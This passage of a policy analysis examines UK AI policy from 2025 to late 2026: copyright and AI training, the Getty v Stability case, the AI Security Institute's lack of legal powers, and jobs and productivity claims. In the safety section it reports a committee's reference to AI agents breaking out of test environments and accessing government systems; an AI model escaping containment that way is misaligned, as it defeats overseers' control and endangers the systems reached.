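Options 1 and 3 differ mostly in who has to act. Under option 1, the company must find the novelist and ask her permission. Under option 3, she must know about the rule and opt out in a form that the company's software can recognise. A notice on her website would not help if somebody had posted another copy elsewhere. Developers prefer an opt-out because they use millions of works, and finding the owner of each would be slow and expensive. Disclosure matters under every option, because she cannot enforce her rights without knowing that a company has used her book.

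### Had ministers already decided?

The five MPs who raised copyright were Collins, Pete Wishart of the SNP, and the Conservatives Caroline Dinenage, John Whittingdale and John Cooper. No Labour MP did. Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, made the main objection. The consultation had six weeks left and included the option of keeping the existing law, but the government was accepting a plan that called for changing it. She said this "makes a nonsense of that consultation". The music industry had the same worry, and Complete Music Update (2025) wrote that the Plan implied ministers had already picked an option.

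Kyle told Dinenage that she did not understand the idea of a consultation and that the government was "open minded". When Wishart asked for an assurance that the copyright regime would remain in place, Kyle said that he wanted more licensing, not less, but did not give the assurance. Cooper called the opt-out a watering down of the law, and Kyle replied that it was only one part of a package. Whittingdale asked whether the consultation would consider stronger protection. This was option 1 in the consultation, but Kyle did not confirm this. He said that he wanted to strengthen creators' rights and defended the case for reform.

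The Response partly supports Kyle, because the UK government gave no verdict in it on recommendation 24. Ministers can also state a preference and still listen. But Kyle told MPs in the same session that he was accepting every recommendation, and he could not accept this one while keeping all four options open. The law firm Osborne Clarke read recommendation 24 as requiring, at a minimum, an exception with an opt-out, which would rule out options 0 and 1. The government also promised in the Response to "ensure that we have a competitive copyright regime", repeating Clifford's word "competitive". Dinenage had good reason to be suspicious, even though the government later changed its mind.

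Kyle's second argument was that there would not be "so many outstanding court cases" if the law were satisfactory. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which campaigns for rights holders, had already rejected this reasoning in its statement on the Plan. It said UK law clearly did not allow commercial text and data mining without a licence, and that the only uncertainty was about who had used which works. The coalition was largely right about copying in the UK. A lawsuit can also arise because one side has broken a clear rule, or because nobody outside an AI company knows what it copied.

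He also said that Britain had world-class creative and AI industries and that he would not choose between them. That aim is reasonable, and many companies belong to both industries. But it leaves open the legal question of whether developers must ask permission to use a work or authors must object to its use, and either rule puts the burden on one of them.

### The fight in Parliament and the change of position

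The dispute moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. The Lords and Commons sent the bill back and forth over copyright before compromising, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left copyright law unchanged but required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on how AI developers use copyright works. These requirements are in sections 135 and 136, with a deadline of 18 March 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Copyright and AI Report* (2026).

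CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a law firm's summary, noted that the government's January 2026 dashboard listed work on recommendation 24 as "yet to begin". Text and data mining reform had indeed not begun, but officials had run a consultation and were preparing two statutory documents. The one-year report did not mention the reform.

The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) says the vast majority of the creative industries rejected the opt-out. DLA Piper (2026) reported that a Lords committee also opposed it on 6 March 2026 and urged the government to put licensing first.

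The government published both documents on the day of the deadline and dropped its preference for option 3. Commentators disagreed about how much this settled. Among law firms, Reed Smith's headline called the opt-out "dead", Osborne Clarke wrote that all options remained open, and Addleshaw Goddard called the report "a pause and reset". Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported more precisely that ministers had ruled out option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out, but could still return to some other exception.

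The economic evidence turned out to be weak. Clifford had stated as fact that legal uncertainty "is hindering innovation". Fourteen months later, the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* described the effect of the existing law on the economy as "uncertain" and said only that it was "potentially limiting growth". Officials did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis because the evidence had significant gaps, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. This does not prove Clifford wrong, but the government accepted his diagnosis before it had the evidence to test it.

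Ministers promised further work instead of a new law, including a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and a review of how creators can control the use of their work online. In August 2026 the new business and science department answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had 10,463 signatures and asked for developers to have a legal duty to disclose the works they train on. The department said it was considering the idea and would not change copyright law unless confident the changes were workable. It also repeated Kyle's line that the country did not need to choose between the two industries.

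In October, Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, that it was unclear which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright after the July reorganisation (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas would start, which the government had originally planned for the summer.

### The courts and the law in December 2026

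The courts have not filled the gap. In the main British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because the model did not store copies of the pictures and so was not an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* argues that the appeal will leave some of those questions open.

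Getty Images v Stability AI partly vindicates Kyle, because it exposed legal doubt about models trained abroad and then offered in the UK. However, a UK copyright exception with an opt-out for rights holders would not have removed that doubt, because it would apply to copying in the UK, and Stability's defence was that it had done the copying elsewhere.

EU law, which Clifford uses as his benchmark, is also unsettled. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns a model's output, so a developer could comply with the opt-out rule in training and still face claims over the model's answers.

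In December 2026 the UK's rules on text and data mining were the same as when Kyle spoke. According to the legal summary *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, there was no clear exception for commercial AI training, and whether any other exception applied would depend heavily on the facts. A company still generally needs a licence to copy the novelist's book in the UK for a commercial model. If it copies the book abroad and offers the finished model to British customers, she probably has no UK copyright claim over the model itself, unless the Court of Appeal overturns the Getty ruling. In either case, UK copyright law does not require the company to tell her that it used the book.

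## Safety and jobs

Kyle said even less about safety than about data in his prepared text. He mentioned AI safety once, as a field in which Britain had already led the world, before turning to the "opportunities". Three Liberal Democrats and a Labour MP asked him about the dangers of AI, and two other Labour MPs asked about job losses and a lack of skills.

### Four questions about safety

Collins wanted "the right guardrails" so that developers would build safety into AI from the start. Kyle gave her the same commitment on safety that he applied to public data, but he did not name a rule or regulator.

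Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat, asked Kyle what he had discussed with the Home Office about preparing the police for crimes involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and disinformation. Kyle said his department was in touch with the Home Office, as it was with every frontline service, to ensure that "AI is used and the potential is embraced". His answer was about services using AI, whereas she had asked about policing its misuse. He added that safety had to come first, but said nothing about police training or money. The government later acted on one kind of deepfake. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that he had been the minister who banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

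Mike Martin, also a Liberal Democrat, raised military targeting. He said that an algorithm can help an army decide whom to kill, and that the army gains a greater advantage the faster it decides. But he said that if the army kills the wrong person, the legal and ethical framework for war "disappears". He asked for a broad outline of Kyle's talks with the Ministry of Defence. Kyle did not describe the talks, but said that the two departments were in touch and that the government would use the technology "ethically and appropriately".

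Labour MP Warinder Juss asked for the "specific steps" that would make AI safe, and Kyle gave him the fullest answer of the four. According to Parallel Parliament, Kyle devoted one sentence to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, saying it did "world-class work". He then said that a bill before Parliament was part of giving people control over their data, and that he wanted departments to publish the algorithms they used.

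Publishing algorithms could help somebody whom a government computer system has treated unfairly, but it would not stop a criminal from using a powerful model to break into a hospital's network. The data bill was also a doubtful example of protection. Three days later Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the Lords why the government was using the bill to weaken people's rights over automated decisions about them.

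### The law that nobody mentioned

The government had already promised a law on the most powerful models. None of the 38 MPs asked about it, and Kyle did not bring it up. Mak came closest when he asked Kyle to rule out aligning with the EU's rules on AI, but Kyle did not answer him.

The UK government promised the law in the July 2024 written statement that announced the Plan. It said it would place requirements on the small number of companies developing the most powerful models, and would avoid new rules for people and businesses that merely use AI. The law would also put AISI on a statutory footing, giving it a permanent remit from Parliament. Without that footing, ministers can close or redirect the institute by their own decision. A consultation would follow "shortly".

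Six months later DSIT had still not launched it. In recommendation 23, Clifford said only that the government should keep supporting and expanding AISI. The government agreed in the Response, adding that DSIT would consult on the law and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. It gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. Kyle therefore had two specific steps to offer Juss, in a document his own department had published that day.

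Peers were quicker than MPs to ask about the government's planned AI bill. When the Lords took the statement on 16 January, Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, asked for the bill's timeline, according to Hansard (2025). Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point where people use it. He said the government would keep its manifesto commitment to "binding requirements" on developers of the most powerful models, but he did not give a date.

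Two other Conservatives disagreed about whether to legislate. Lord Holmes wanted a much broader law than the government planned, with a new AI authority and a responsible officer for AI in organisations. Lord Vaizey said legislation was "the last thing we need" and that ministers should focus on carrying out the Plan. Vallance sided with neither and talked about delivery.

### A larger institute with no legal powers

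Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would focus on threats such as cyber attacks, weapons and serious crime, and would not cover bias. A month earlier, Vallance had told Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, that the risk of AI entrenching bias was "an important safety issue".

The institute has since gained staff, money and political weight. It moved to the Cabinet Office when Burnham broke up DSIT. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), says that by October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Later that month HM Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. The money was part of a Budget that put over £700 million into AI safety and British technology firms,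 according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The government has therefore carried out Clifford's recommendation 23.

The government has not carried out the commitment it added to Matt Clifford's recommendation. In November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes AISI's work as "invaluable" but points out that it "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. Companies do not have to show AISI a new model before release or tell it about an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company can release it anyway.

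The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no power to stop a deployment, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and weak protection for whistleblowers. It pointed to recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

Narayan's written statement supports the committee's view that voluntary access is weak. He told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to models before release. They probably would not have needed to do this if that access had been secure. He did not mention the consultation promised in 2024 or a statutory footing for AISI.

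### From a frontier AI bill to a clause on cyber security

In autumn 2026 ministers had not decided how much to regulate AI. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

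On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

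The powers may be much wider than that. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explained how they could reach a developer in California. If an energy company used the developer's AI model, the model and the developer could both count as critical suppliers to an essential service. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

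In an opinion piece against the amendment, Smith objects mainly to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, which left about a day to examine it. The objection is fair because in 2024 ministers promised to consult before legislating on AI developers, but here they proposed the powers first and left the industry consultation and detailed rules until later.

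The clause is also a poor substitute for the bill promised in 2024. According to Smith, it covers developers based on who their customers are, while the earlier proposal would have covered the most powerful models regardless of who used them. A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of the ten gaps it had identified.

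### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's clearest case against a general law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that Britain would be worse off if it legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He also said that much of the race was between the US and China, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

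Officials also fear that American companies would stop giving AISI early access to their models if Britain set up a new regulator, Constantin wrote, citing The Guardian. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

This reverses the government's earlier reasoning. In July 2024 ministers argued that the law would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and strengthening public trust. By December 2026 Reynolds was arguing that the law could drive the best models away.

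The fear has some basis. Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, as Smith points out, and its market is smaller than the EU's, so a company would lose less by leaving. But Smith also cites the best available figures on the problem, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a law on general-purpose models and the UK does not, so a UK law cannot have caused the delays British users already face. Even if the EU's law explained the whole difference between the two figures, it would have affected about four releases in every hundred.

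The access argument also applies to only part of what the government promised. A duty to submit models for testing might deter an American company, but giving AISI a permanent remit in law would require nothing of that company, so Reynolds's argument does not explain why the government has not done it.

Narayan made a different argument in his October speech, that expertise matters more than statutes. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate of four in 1833. This is a good argument for funding AISI but an odd one for leaving it without powers, because the inspectors got their right to enter mills from an Act of Parliament.

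Both sides want an international agreement. Burnham has made AI a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee is taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety. They disagree about what Britain should do before there is an agreement. Shortly before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

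### Thirteen thousand jobs

Kyle told Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, that the week's £14 billion of investment would create "up to 13,000 jobs", rounding down the 13,250 in the government's press release. Catherine Fookes, the Labour MP for Monmouthshire, told Kyle that one company, Vantage Data Centres, would create 11,500 jobs, which is 87% of the 13,250.

Kyle did not say how many of the jobs would last. A data centre needs many builders for a few years and a much smaller staff to run it afterwards. In the Lords, Markham said that of the 5,000 new AI jobs he had read about, 4,500 were in construction and "only 500 are in AI itself". Vallance did not dispute the split. At the same ratio, about 1,300 of the government's 13,250 jobs would be permanent, but the ratio may not hold for the whole pledge because Markham's total does not match the government's.

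The later figures also don't separate construction from permanent work. In January 2026 ministers told Parliament that AI Growth Zones would "support" up to 15,000 jobs, including more than 3,400 in Lanarkshire. That would be one job for every £1.9 million of expected private investment across the zones, and one for every £2.4 million in Lanarkshire. Construction jobs are still worth having, especially in places that have lost their industry, but the case for data centres rests mainly on what other businesses can do with the computing power.

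### A £27 billion productivity gain

Kyle made that wider case to Jon Pearce, a Labour MP who had asked about small businesses. He said that if firms across Britain fully adopted digital technology, productivity would rise by 0.5% and the Treasury would gain £27 billion of "fiscal headroom". Fiscal headroom is how much a chancellor could raise spending or cut taxes without breaking the government's borrowing rules. Kyle attributed the estimate to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, but did not name a document.

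The claim cannot be right as he stated it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee equates 1.3% of UK output with £38 billion, which makes the whole economy about £2.9 trillion. A single 0.5% rise in productivity would then add about £15 billion of output, so the Treasury could not collect £27 billion from it even by taxing all of it.

The sum is correct if annual productivity growth is half a percentage point higher. After five years the economy would be about 2.5% larger, or £73 billion. Taxes take a little over a third of national income, so the Treasury would receive roughly £27 billion. Kyle probably described an estimate of faster annual growth as a one-off gain.

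Read that way, his figure is fairly cautious. OECD estimates cited by the committee suggest that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity over the next decade. In his written statement of July 2024, Kyle used an IMF estimate of up to 1.5% a year. All these figures depend on businesses using the technology. Lord McNicol, a Labour peer, told the Lords that only 25% of small and medium-sized firms were using AI, though 42% wanted to.

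### Who might lose work

Jacob Collier, the Labour MP for Burton and Uttoxeter, said the area had already lost industry and now faced job displacement and skills shortages. He asked how the government would make sure that AI brought lasting, skilled jobs to places like his constituency.

Kyle said that such communities were "front and centre" of his plans. He said that earlier technological revolutions had harmed them, "but that will not happen on our watch", though he did not attach any policy to this promise.

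Andrew Pakes, the Labour MP for Peterborough, asked what progress DSIT was making on measuring the AI skills gap. Kyle said he was working with the Education Secretary and wanted every community to have equal access to the technology. He did not give a date, although the government had said in the Response that Skills England would produce an assessment by spring 2025. He also did not answer Collins's questions about lifelong learning and people who lack internet access or digital skills.

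The government set a deadline of autumn 2027 for acting on Clifford's recommendation to help universities produce more AI graduates and teach the skills that industry needs. Markham said that the technology would have "moved on massively" by then. Vallance agreed that training could not wait, and said that Skills England would report on its first phase of work very soon.

In January 2026, a year after the statement, the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with an expert panel that includes trade unions, and raised its target for training workers in AI skills from 7.5 million to 10 million by 2030. It said it and its partners had delivered over a million courses in six months. At that pace they would train roughly 10 million workers by the end of 2030, but only if no worker took more than one course. The number of courses also does not show whether they helped anyone keep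 a job or find a better one.

In October 2026 HM Treasury promised another £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how the country should prepare. The government was still studying this 21 months after Kyle had ruled out harm to industrial towns. Narayan was more careful in his speech that month. "I won't promise that we can stop change," he said, but the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost". Unlike Kyle's assurance, this allows that jobs may disappear. Keeping Narayan's promise could also cost far more than the £10 million a year, which covers only research and not support for people who lose their jobs.
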